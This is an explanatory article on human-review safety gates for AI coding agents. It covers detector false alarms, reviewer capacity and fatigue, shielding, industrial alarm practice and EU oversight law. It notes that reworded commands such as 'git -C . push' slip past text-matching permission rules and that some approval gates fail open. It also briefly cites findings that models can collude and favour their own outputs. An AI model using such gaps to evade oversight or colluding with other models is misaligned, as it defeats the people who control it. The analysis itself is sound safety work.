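# Keeping human-in-the-loop AI safety systems usable: escalation, false alarms and reviewer capacity

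## How human-review safety systems work and how they fail

A human-review safety system pauses a machine before an uncertain or risky action until a person decides whether it should go ahead. Engineers often call this keeping a "human in the loop". The idea is older than AI. Hospital monitors, cockpit warnings and power station alarm panels all rely on a person to judge a machine's signal. Robotaxi companies also employ remote staff to help cars that cannot handle a situation on their own. Human review is now used with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on a computer, because some of their actions delete or leak data.

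A developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. The agent then proposes to check its fix by running the project's tests with the command `npm test`. In the tool's Manual mode, a box showing the command and the line "This command requires approval" appears before the command runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands of this kind, approve it and switch to an automatic mode, or reject it.

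### The parts of a review system

The detector is the rule or model that decides which actions to flag. In Claude Code's Manual mode, it is largely a list of rules. Claude Code checks each command against rules that forbid it, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow it, and applies the first match. Commands that only read files mostly run without a prompt. Because the rules match a command's text, rewording the command can keep them from matching. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, does not match the same operation written as `git -C . push`.

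Other detectors score each action. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) gives an action *a* a risk score *s(a)* between 0 and 100. If the score is below a threshold *θ*, the action runs. Otherwise the system escalates it to a person, who decides. A lower threshold means more questions but fewer dangerous actions that run unreviewed, so choosing *θ* requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Turan sets a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked outright, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for asking about a safe action. Turan chose these penalties, and a different ratio would change the best threshold.

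Escalated actions enter a queue. With one developer and one agent, the queue rarely holds more than a single prompt, but it matters a great deal when dozens of agents share a few reviewers. Reviewer capacity is the number of cases, or minutes of review, that the available people can handle in a given time. The reviewer can also be a model, called an automated reviewer. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's guide to the tool's permission modes.

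The reviewer's answer also has to change what happens. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word "control" for measures that act before or while a system operates, and use "oversight" mainly for later review and governance. An approval prompt is meant to be control, but they write that when the person's job is to confirm a decision the machine has already made, the arrangement puts a "veneer of human oversight" on an automated process. Software faults can have the same effect. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes building an approval queue that was supposed to hold certain actions for a person. An audit found scripts that skipped the approval step whenever a required component was missing. Engineers say that such a gate "fails open", and reading the policy document would not have revealed the fault.

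### When nobody answers

A blocking gate holds an action until someone answers. The `npm test` prompt is a blocking gate, so if the developer goes to lunch, the command waits. A non-blocking gate lets the action proceed if nobody answers in time. Google's coding agent Jules, for example, presents a plan before it writes code, and if the user navigates away, it eventually approves the plan on a timer. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says this means there is "no need to babysit".

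Some systems treat silence as a refusal. In the code editor Cursor, an agent's request to switch its working mode expires after 15 seconds, and the agent then receives a rejection that the user never gave, according to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. When Claude Code runs as a background script with nobody to ask, actions that need approval fail unless the operator has arranged another way to approve them. Anthropic applies the same rule to its automated reviewer, so an action does not run if the server's check returns no verdict. Treating silence as a refusal protects as well as a blocking gate does, since nothing flagged runs without an answer, but it also leaves harmless work undone, sometimes without the user noticing.

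Instead of fully waiting or proceeding, an agent can hold the flagged action and continue the rest of its task. A rejection may then arrive after the agent has taken other steps that assume approval. Jarmak therefore wants designers to specify what pauses during a review: the single action, the whole task, or every agent in the fleet. Pausing too little makes a late rejection less effective, while pausing too much lets one ambiguous case hold up a lot of unrelated work.

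### Why most flags are false alarms

A false alarm is a flag on a harmless action. A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, and its catch rate is the share of dangerous actions it flags. The likelihood that a flagged action is a real danger is the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are on dangerous actions. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous, so a reviewer can't work it out from the false-alarm rate and catch rate alone.

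Suppose a company's agents perform 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous actions and flags only 1% of the harmless ones would still produce mostly false alarms. It would flag 9 dangerous actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are real, would be 0.9%. At 3 minutes each, the reviews would take about 50 hours a day, more than six people could do in an eight-hour shift with no breaks. If the false-alarm rate dropped to 0.1% and nothing else changed, the detector would produce about 109 flags a day, which would take about 5.5 hours to review, and precision would rise to 8%.

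The general relation is a case of Bayes' rule. With *c* for the detector's catch rate, *f* for its false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

precision = (*c* × *b*) / (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When dangers are rare, precision is low unless the false-alarm rate is about as small as the base rate. For half the flags in this example to be real, the detector could flag at most about one in 11,000 harmless actions. Improving the catch rate hardly helps, because even a detector that caught every dangerous action would have a precision of only about 1% if its false-alarm rate were 1%.

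A detector that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more dangers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for two stages of the same system. A fast first filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After a slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose to 17%. The table applies these rates to the same imaginary company.

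| Detector | False-alarm rate | Detector catch rate | Flags a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 1% | 1% | 90% | about 1,009 | 0.9% | about 50 hours |
| Worked example, 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | about 109 | 8% | about 5.5 hours |
| Anthropic, first filter only | 8.5% | 93.4% | about 8,500 | 0.1% | about 425 hours |
| Anthropic, both stages | 0.4% | 83% | about 408 | 2% | about 20 hours |

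On these figures, the second stage cuts review by about 400 hours a day and lets through about one more of every ten dangerous actions. Many operators would accept that tradeoff, but the catch rates are uncertain. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, while the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The review hours are hypothetical, because in auto mode a flag normally goes back to the agent, which tries another route, rather than to a person.

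Rare danger also makes it hard to tell from an approval rate whether a reviewer is careful, since careful and careless reviewers would both approve nearly 100% of cases. In the first worked example, a reviewer who read every case and never made a mistake would approve 99.1% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many of them click through without reading. They may well do so, but careful review could also produce a rate that high.

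All these rates depend on someone being able to tell which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewer personas and label 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious persona labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but the base rate, and therefore every other number, still changes with who does the labeling.

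### Four factors that multiply

A dangerous action has to pass four points before a person stops it. The safety system must be switched on for that action. The detector must flag it. Someone must look at it before it takes effect, and that person must recognise the danger and refuse. The share of dangerous actions that the whole system stops is therefore a product:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share of actions covered (not bypassed) × detector catch rate × share reviewed in time × reviewer catch rate

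Each factor covers only the dangerous actions that the previous stage passed on. For example, the reviewer catch rate is the share of the dangerous actions shown to the reviewer that the reviewer stops. If four stages each work 90% of the time, together they stop only about 66% of dangerous actions.

Anthropic has published rough values for some of these factors in Claude Code. On coverage, it reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands. On reviewers, it had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Developers guarding their own machines may do better, since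 the testers were in a test environment rather than working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figure in support of a product change.

If a system has 75% coverage, the worked example's 90% detector, timely review of every flag and a 13.6% reviewer catch rate, its overall catch rate is 0.75 × 0.90 × 1 × 0.136, or about 9%. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. It treats sessions as if they were actions, and some of the bypassed sessions probably run inside isolated containers where little can go wrong. In this example, there is much more to gain from improving review than from improving the detector. Raising the detector's catch rate from 90% to 99% would lift the overall rate from 9% to 10%, while raising the reviewers' catch rate to 50% would lift it to 34%.

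The factors also affect one another. Lowering the threshold raises the detector's catch rate but also sends more cases, most of them harmless, to the same reviewers. Their queue grows, so they reach a smaller share of cases in time, and their scrutiny may decline as requests accumulate, which is called approval fatigue. Users tired of interruptions also bypass the system. Turan compares two hypothetical detectors guarding the same coding agent, one that escalates five actions a day and one that escalates five hundred. The second looks safer only if one assumes that the reviewer reads the three-hundredth request as carefully as the third. In Turan's simulation, the least danger got through when the system escalated only some actions, but Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer would tire, so the result shows only that the effect is possible.

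Escalating more cases helps as long as the proportional gain in the detector's catch rate exceeds the combined proportional loss in the other three factors. Suppose a lower threshold raises the detector's catch rate from 80% to 90%, but reviewers, facing more cases, catch 62% of the dangers they see instead of 70%. The combined catch rate stays at about 56% (0.80 × 0.70 before, 0.90 × 0.62 after). An operator could easily fail to notice the eight-point drop in reviewer performance that cancels the detector's ten-point gain. Much of the dispute over escalation is about whether real reviewers lose that much, which is an empirical question.

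The third factor works differently at blocking and non-blocking gates. Suppose the company in the worked example has 20 hours of reviewer time a day for its 50 hours of flags. Reviewers get through about 400 cases and leave about 600. At a non-blocking gate, those 600 actions go ahead unseen, including on average five or six of the day's nine flagged dangers. At a blocking gate, no action runs until someone has reviewed it, so the third factor is effectively 1, and late review holds up work instead of letting dangerous actions through. About 600 actions, nearly all harmless, are still waiting the next morning when another thousand flags begin to arrive.

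Stopping work is the safer way to fail for a single day, but a stalled company is unlikely to leave the gate alone for long. Managers press reviewers to clear the backlog, which threatens the fourth factor, or users write standing exceptions, which reduce the first. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allow any script in a language such as Python, and so allow almost any action. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose that operators set a maximum review load in advance to avoid overloading reviewers. When the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Slowing and pausing deliberately hold up some work to protect the quality of each review.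 Reid and colleagues also warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before a failure gets past them, which leaves an operator with no incident to learn from.

"Operational survivability", which is not an established term, here means whether a safety system, under its real workload, stays switched on, keeps up with its queue and still catches dangerous actions. Reid and colleagues use "oversight saturation" for cases where agents outpace their reviewers, and Anthropic's engineers call false positives "survivable" when the agent only has to retry after each one. Neither term covers protections that users have switched off, which stop nothing, however good their detectors are.

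People disagree about how much a system should escalate to human reviewers. Some think it should ask whenever there is doubt, because a needless question takes minutes and a missed danger may be irreversible. Others would limit escalation to what reviewers can handle. A third group would leave routine approvals to automated reviewers or replace them with firm limits on what an agent can reach. These groups disagree about whether frequent requests make reviewers miss real dangers, at what point a review queue falls behind, what goes unnoticed when operators cut back alarms, and whether operators can tell if human review still works.

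## The case for escalating whenever there is doubt

People who want a system to ask whenever there is doubt argue that failing to ask can do much more harm than asking needlessly. Leaked customer records can't be recalled, but a reviewer can soon make up the minutes lost to a needless question. Operators can also raise the threshold later if the system asks too often, whereas if it asks too rarely, they may not find out until a disaster happens. Waymo reasoned similarly when it had its robotaxis ask remote staff to confirm what to do at some dark traffic lights.

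### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action causes harm if it runs, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a perfect reviewer, who stops every harmful action and approves every harmless one, the only cost is *c*. Escalating is therefore cheaper whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

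Suppose a harmful action would cost $100,000 and a review costs $5, for three minutes of someone's time at $100 an hour. A review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 20,000. Even an action that is 99.99% certain to be harmless should be reviewed, because the remaining 1 in 10,000 risk carries an expected loss of $10, twice the cost of the review.

That is also the average risk in the imaginary company described earlier, whose agents perform 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. With no detector, the company should review everything, spending $500,000 a day to prevent $1 million in losses. With the detector that has a 1% false-alarm rate, it would spend about $5,000 a day reviewing 1,009 flags and prevent $900,000 in losses. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is real, yet the average review costs $5 and saves about $890. Low precision is therefore a weak objection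 to escalation as long as the reviewer is perfect. The detector misses one dangerous action a day, but finding it would mean reviewing about 99,000 unflagged actions. That would be worthwhile only if a harmful action cost more than about $500,000, in which case a person should review every action.

Uncertainty about the risk can strengthen the case for escalating. Suppose a developer thinks a command is equally likely to have a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in a million chance of causing harm. The average is slightly above 1 in 20,000, which is enough to escalate, and nearly all of it comes from the higher estimate. An operator who has some doubt about a reassuring risk score should therefore give a lot of weight to the possibility that the risk is higher.

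Negligence law makes a similar comparison. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a responsible director could not deploy an AI agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They reason that the law weighs the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm from an agent acting at scale without human review.

Turan's 50-to-1 penalties, by contrast, put the threshold at about 1 in 50, roughly 400 times higher than 1 in 20,000. The rule also gives no reason to ask about an agent in a disposable container with no access to anything valuable, because *L* is close to zero there. In its strongest form, then, this view recommends asking about any action that could plausibly cause a large loss, which means asking far less often than for every action.

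### What a formal guarantee covers

An engineer can use the threshold to guarantee that no action above risk *x* runs without approval. The guarantee holds regardless of workload, provided every action goes through the gate. A gate that fails open, like the one Jarmak's audit found, breaks the guarantee.

The guarantee covers less than it may seem. It allows actions below the threshold to run without approval. If 100,000 actions a day each carried a risk just under 1 in 20,000, they would cause about five harmful events a day without breaching it. The guarantee also depends on accurate estimates of each action's risk. For actions above the threshold, it requires only that someone approve them, so it would still be met if a reviewer approved everything within a second.

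In some small artificial worlds, a program can compute the risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid world in which an agent must cross slippery ground to a goal without falling into lava. The software generates a probabilistic model of the world and calculates the lowest achievable chance of reaching the lava. A "shield" then restricts the agent's moves according to a chosen risk threshold and, depending on the threshold, keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava. Nobody has a comparable model of a company's servers, staff and customers, so the risk of a shell command has to be estimated, and any guarantee applies only to that estimate.

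In computer science, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every harmless action eventually runs. "No action above risk *x* runs without approval" is a safety property. A system that does nothing satisfies it, and so does one that blocks actions until they are approved when no reviewer is available. Adding a liveness property rules out such systems but is still a weak requirement, because a reply after a year counts as "eventually". An operator needs a deadline, such as an answer to every request within an hour.

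In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A shield blocks or replaces the program's unsafe choices, and research on shields answers the do-nothing objection by requiring them to interfere as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proves that its shields are correct and interfere minimally. A correct shield keeps every possible run within the safety specification and always leaves the learner at least one available action, so it can't achieve safety by forbidding everything. The proof relies on a simplified model of the environment, and the learner can still reach an unsafe state if that model is wrong.

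*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the minimum precisely. An engineer could build a correct shield by overwriting everything an agent does with the choices of a policy already known to be safe, but that shield would interfere all the time. A shield that never interfered would leave an unsafe agent unsafe. If *J*(*S*, *A*) is the set of interferences by shield *S* with agent *A*, a correct shield *S* is "minimally correct" when, for every agent *A* and every other correct shield *S′* under consideration,

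*J*(*S*, *A*) ⊆ *J*(*S′*, *A*).

In other words, it intervenes only where every correct shield would. A designer can also assign a penalty to each intervention and look for the correct shield with the lowest total penalty. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shielding to liveness requirements, which require that some good event eventually happens. It measures interference in two ways: how much the shield changes the distribution of the agent's histories, and how many non-optimal choices it is expected to force. Minimal interference is harder to define for liveness because no finite stretch of behaviour proves that the good event will never happen.

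If every question to a person counts as an interference, an operator should choose the gate that sends the fewest questions while still keeping the guarantee. This answers the complaint that people who favour caution want a system to escalate everything. They put safety first and reduce interruptions only as far as safety allows. If 1,000 actions a day really exceed the threshold, even a minimally interfering gate sends reviewers 1,000 questions, whether or not anyone has time to answer them.

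### Counting both errors in industrial safety

Engineers in the process industries have long quantified both missed dangers and false alarms. A safety instrumented function is a set of sensors, a controller and valves that shuts down a process when, for example, its pressure rises too far. Engineers call it a failure on demand when the function doesn't act even though the pressure is too high, and a spurious trip when it shuts the plant down though nothing is wrong.

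Even in an industry where a missed danger can mean an explosion, the international standard IEC 61511 limits false alarms. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) reports that the standard requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each function, though safety engineers often ignore the requirement. False trips reduce production, and frequent ones undermine operators' trust, so operators may bypass the function. Each restart also gives people another chance to make a mistake.

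Designers can change both error rates by changing how many sensors they use and how many must detect high pressure to trigger a shutdown. A function may rely on one sensor, either of two, or at least two of three. The table simplifies Ye's formulas by leaving out faults that the equipment detects itself. Here λ is the hourly rate of hidden faults that stop a sensor from detecting danger, *s* the hourly rate of faults that make it trip falsely, *T* the number of hours between tests and *R* the repair time in hours. The symbol β is the share of faults that affect all the sensors at once (common-cause failures).

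| Arrangement | Chance of failure on demand | Spurious trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λ*T* / 2 | *s* |
| Either of two | ((1 − β)λ*T*)² / 3 + βλ*T* / 2 | 2*s* |
| Two of three | ((1 − β)λ*T*)² + βλ*T* / 2 | 6(1 − β)²*s*²*R* + β*s* |

On average, a hidden fault begins halfway between two tests, so a single sensor's chance of failure is λ*T* / 2. An either-of-two arrangement misses a danger only if both sensors have failed, but a false signal from either one stops the plant. With two-of-three voting, any of three pairs of failures can cause a miss, so the independent part of the formula is three times as large as for either-of-two. A false trip, though, happens only if a second sensor goes wrong before anyone has repaired the first.

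The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives realistic inputs for a pressure sensor. λ and *s* are each 5 in 10 million per hour, or roughly one fault every 228 years. The sensor is tested once a year, and a repair takes eight hours. The next table applies the formulas to these numbers, first with fully independent faults and then with 10% of faults shared.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand, independent faults | Failure on demand, 10% shared | Spurious trips a year across 1,000 functions, independent faults | Spurious trips a year across 1,000 functions, 10% shared |
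|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 457 | 1 in 457 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Either of two | 1 in 156,000 | 1 in 4,500 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Two of three | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 0.0001 | 0.4 |

A safety system that trips when either of two sensors signals danger resembles a policy of escalating on any doubt. It misses far fewer dangers than a single sensor but produces twice as many false trips. A system that trips only when at least two of three sensors signal danger has fewer misses and fewer false trips than a single sensor, so a designer who can add more independent evidence can reduce misses without accepting more false alarms.

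Common-cause failures, in which sensors share a fault, remove much of the benefit of adding sensors. When 10% of faults are shared, a second or third sensor makes failure on demand only about ten times less likely than with one sensor, instead of more than a hundred times. Raising the shared portion to 15% makes the two-of-three arrangement nearly half again as likely to fail, with the probability rising from 0.000236 to 0.000344 in the 61508 Association's fuller calculation. Shared faults also cause almost all of that arrangement's remaining spurious trips. In an either-of-two arrangement, they slightly lower the spurious trip rate, according to exida's *Frequently Asked Question*, an effect that Ye's formula leaves out.

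The same arithmetic applies to detectors for AI agents. Suppose the imaginary company runs several detectors, each with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, escalating when either of two detectors flags an action catches 99% of dangers and sends reviewers about 2,000 cases a day. Escalating when two of three agree catches about 97% and sends reviewers about 40 cases a day. But if a tenth of the detectors' errors are shared, the number of harmless actions flagged under two-of-three voting rises from about 30 a day to about 124. Detectors built on similar language models may well share more errors than that. Blycha and colleagues cite findings that models can collude and that they favour their own outputs, and recommend spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

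Better detection also does little to make the later parts of a safety system more reliable. In the 61508 Association's example, the valves account for about 80% of the whole safety function's chance of failure, so adding sensors would barely reduce it. In an escalation system, the human reviewer does the valve's job, because nothing stops until the reviewer refuses. The valve has a known failure rate and is tested yearly, but the cost rule assumes that the reviewer never fails.

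### What European law requires of human oversight

The European Union has passed a law requiring human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside these categories.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. The article doesn't require a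 person to approve each decision, so continuous monitoring with a stop button could be enough in some settings.

Article 14 also addresses the risk that the overseer fails, by requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a modest requirement, and the article sets no limit on how many cases one person may review and no minimum share of errors that the person must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive measurements of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that the training mentions automation bias, but finding out whether overseers notice errors would require measurement.

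The law goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so either person can stop the action. If each reviewer would catch 70% of false matches and their errors were independent, together they would catch 91%. But two people looking at the same misleading pair of photographs may well make the same mistake, in which case the second reviewer adds little. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it need not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

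None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including biometrics and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

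### Deciding in advance when to ask

Article 14 leaves open which actions should be referred to a person. Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture called AULA (Autonomy Under Law Architecture), in which the legally responsible person would decide this in advance by approving a set of machine-readable legal clauses. A software component called the legal interlock would check each of the agent's legally significant actions against these clauses before it happens. Blycha and colleagues compare the responsible person to an investor who sets buying and selling prices beforehand and remains responsible for the trades that follow.

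The interlock can allow an action, deny it, escalate it to the responsible person, or forward it to a central system that holds information the interlock lacks. It escalates when the clauses cannot settle a case or when a clause expressly calls for human judgment. For instance, a bank might let its agent make payments up to a limit and require a person to decide on larger ones. The agent cannot suppress or bypass an escalation, and after an approval the interlock carries out exactly the act the person approved.

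AULA also sets a maximum rate of escalation. If requests exceed it, the system restricts what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Restricting the agent gives up some of its work to keep the protection in place, as an advocate of caution would want. Requiring a second approver, though, adds to reviewers' load when they are already busy.

Clauses written in advance can cover only the doubts their drafters had. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could stay within a spending limit and trade only with permitted partners while using prices that mislead customers. They suggest having a second evaluator judge such conduct against the contract's ordinary language and escalate when its judgment differs from the rule's result. That would catch some omissions, provided someone had thought to include the relevant standard in the contract.

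Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that AULA does not ensure the person's judgment is good. It records each approval against a named individual, so an investigator could later identify a reviewer who approved a harmful act without reading the request. The prospect of blame may make some reviewers more careful, but it doesn't give them more time. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls are under way, but Blycha and colleagues have not yet reported results.

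Careless approval could also weaken the gate. Blycha and colleagues expect a learning component to use the responsible person's past decisions to propose new clauses for kinds of action that the person consistently approves. Once the person accepts a proposal, those actions no longer need escalation. This removes pointless questions if the earlier approvals were careful, but if they were reflexive, the reviewer's inattention would lead the system to stop escalating actions that may still need review.

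### The reviewer the argument assumes

The cost rule can justify frequent escalation even if reviewers miss most dangers. If a reviewer catches a fixed share *r* of the dangers shown to them, escalation is worthwhile when *r* × *p* × *L* > *c*. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test of paid developers, the threshold for *p* rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 2,700. At that catch rate, each $5 review of the imaginary company's flags would still prevent about $120 in expected losses.

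They would find it much harder to concede that *r* falls as requests accumulate, as some evidence suggests it does. If it does fall, each new request makes the reviewer slightly worse at all the others. The company's flags carry $900,000 in potential losses a day, so an extra request that lowered the reviewer's catch rate by only a thousandth of a percentage point would add $9 in expected losses, more than the $5 the review itself costs. The rule *p* × *L* > *c* leaves out this added loss, so it is correct only if the reviewer is as reliable on the five-hundredth request as on the first.

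## The case for escalating only as much as reviewers can handle

Reviewers have limited time, and three minutes spent on a harmless request can't go to a dangerous one. People who favor matching escalation to reviewer capacity therefore want an operator to estimate how much careful attention its staff can give and use it where it prevents the most harm. This view developed in process control, where one person at a refinery or power station watches many measurements and an alarm sounds whenever one leaves its normal range.

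### The alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires broke out at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several failings in the control room. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The panel's graphics gave no overview of the process, though an overview might have helped operators notice that the valve reading didn't fit the rest of the plant. During the emergency, the number of alarms made operators respond less effectively, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

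HSE also cites poor maintenance and a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, so fewer alarms might not have prevented the accident. The alarm problem at Milford Haven differs from the low precision described earlier, because in an emergency many of the alarms may be true. One closed valve can raise the level in one vessel, raise the pressure in another and cut the flow to a third, and each change can set off its own alarms. Even a detector with no false alarms could produce more alarms than an operator has time to read.

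In its summary of the accident, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends that plants document the necessary response to each alarm and limit the number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor. It also recommends critical high-level alarms on the drums that collect liquid on its way to the flare, so that liquid removal starts before a drum overfills. The two recommendations are compatible because removing alarms that nobody acts on makes room for critical ones.

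The industry guide EEMUA 191 and the standard ISA-18.2 give engineers a way to measure alarm load. Both use the average number of alarms an operator receives in ten minutes, and both treat an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than one person can respond, as a separate problem. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to diagnose each alarm and act on it. The operator can then handle five alarms in ten minutes, and a sixth must wait or take time from the others. A daily average can hide this kind of overload. An operator who receives 144 alarms a day averages only one every ten minutes, but if 100 of them arrive in a single ten-minute burst, the operator will miss most of them.

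To reduce the load, engineers ask what the operator should do when each alarm sounds. If a standby pump starts by itself when the main pump fails, the operator may have nothing to do, and the event belongs in a log. The same approach works for an AI agent's approval requests. A request is worth sending only if the reviewer might refuse it and has enough information to know when to refuse. A request to run the same harmless test for the fortieth time probably doesn't meet that standard.

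### Putting a price on a reviewer's minute

For a reviewer with catch rate *r*, the cost rule compares *p* × *r* × *L* with the cost of the review, *c*. To allow for scarce attention, let *t* be the minutes a review takes and *w* the value of a reviewer-minute, which is the loss that the same minute would prevent if the reviewer spent it on the best case otherwise left out. Escalation is then worthwhile when

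*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *w* × *t*.

If reviewers have time to spare, *w* is zero and only the direct cost *c* matters. As their time runs short, *w* rises and the least useful reviews are no longer done.

Suppose a company has 300 minutes of reviewer time a day and three classes of flagged action. The reviewers are salaried, so an extra review adds no direct cost and *c* is zero. The saving per case is *p* × *r* × *L*, the average loss a review prevents.

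| Class | Cases | Minutes per case | Saving per case | Minutes for the whole class | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | $100 | 200 | $10 |
| B | 200 | 1 | $20 | 200 | $20 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.5 | $1 | 500 | $2 |

Reviewing everything would take 900 minutes and save $7,000. With 300 minutes, a company that reviewed a third of each class would save about $2,333. If it started with the cases that have the highest savings per case, it would review all of class A and half of class B and save $4,000. The best option is to start with the cases that have the highest savings per minute. The company would then review all of class B and half of class A and save $5,000, or 71% of the possible savings, while leaving 1,010 of the 1,220 cases unreviewed.

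One more minute of review would go to class A and save $10, so *w* is $10. At that price class B passes ($20 saved against $10 of review time), class C fails ($1 against $5) and class A breaks even, which is why the company reviews only part of it. An operator who doesn't know *w* can find it by trial. At $1 a minute every case qualifies and the work takes 900 minutes, more than the reviewers have, so the price is too low. At $12 only class B qualifies and 100 minutes go unused, so the price is too high.

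The ranking depends on how often reviewers catch a danger as well as on the danger itself. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the dangers in class B, and the company then changes the approval screen so that they catch only 20%. The saving per case falls from $20 to $5, and class A should now come first. Raising the risk threshold is therefore not enough to decide what to escalate when capacity is limited. Some high-risk actions are poor candidates for review because the reviewer can't tell a bad one from a good one.

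All of these savings are estimates, and the difficulty of estimating an action's risk applies to them too. But the ranking can be right even if the estimates are off by a fairly large amount, because class C would have to be worth five times its estimated value to compete with class A for reviewers' time.

### Learning when to hand over a case

Computer scientists study a similar problem called "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace it to a method dating back to Chow in 1970 that passes on any case where the model is too uncertain. That method does not account for whether the person would do any better. In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed training the model and the handover rule together, counting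 the person's errors as well as the model's.

Early systems typically assigned a fixed penalty to each question sent to a person. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a question, the system should defer whenever the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than 10 percentage points. It would defer on a case that the person gets right 95% of the time and the model 80%, whether the person was idle or had 500 cases waiting. Wang and Rachev (2026) argue in *Operating Imperfect AI* that a fixed penalty suits crowdsourcing, where a company can buy another answer at a set price. With a fixed team, each new case delays the ones behind it.

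DeCCaF, a system by Alves and colleagues, accounts for workload limits when it assigns cases to analysts. One model estimates whether an application for a bank account is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then distributes a batch of cases to get the best expected decisions without exceeding anyone's limit. If the system considered each case separately, it might send all of them to the best analyst. The limits apply to each batch, such as a day's cases, because a workload that is manageable over a month could still be too much on a single day.

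The researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. In the main setting, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as wrongly rejecting an honest customer. At the lower of two alert rates, the analysts caught about 83% of the frauds shown to them and rejected about 28% of the honest applications. Across all the scenarios, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Each analyst handled roughly a tenth of the cases, so the gain came from deciding who should see which case.

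Alves and colleagues also train the fraud model on all cases, separately from the handover rule. A model that specialised in the cases it normally keeps would do badly when analysts were away and it had to decide the hard ones too. An operator who relies on human review should plan for the same problem, since the system may be weakest on the actions it usually escalates.

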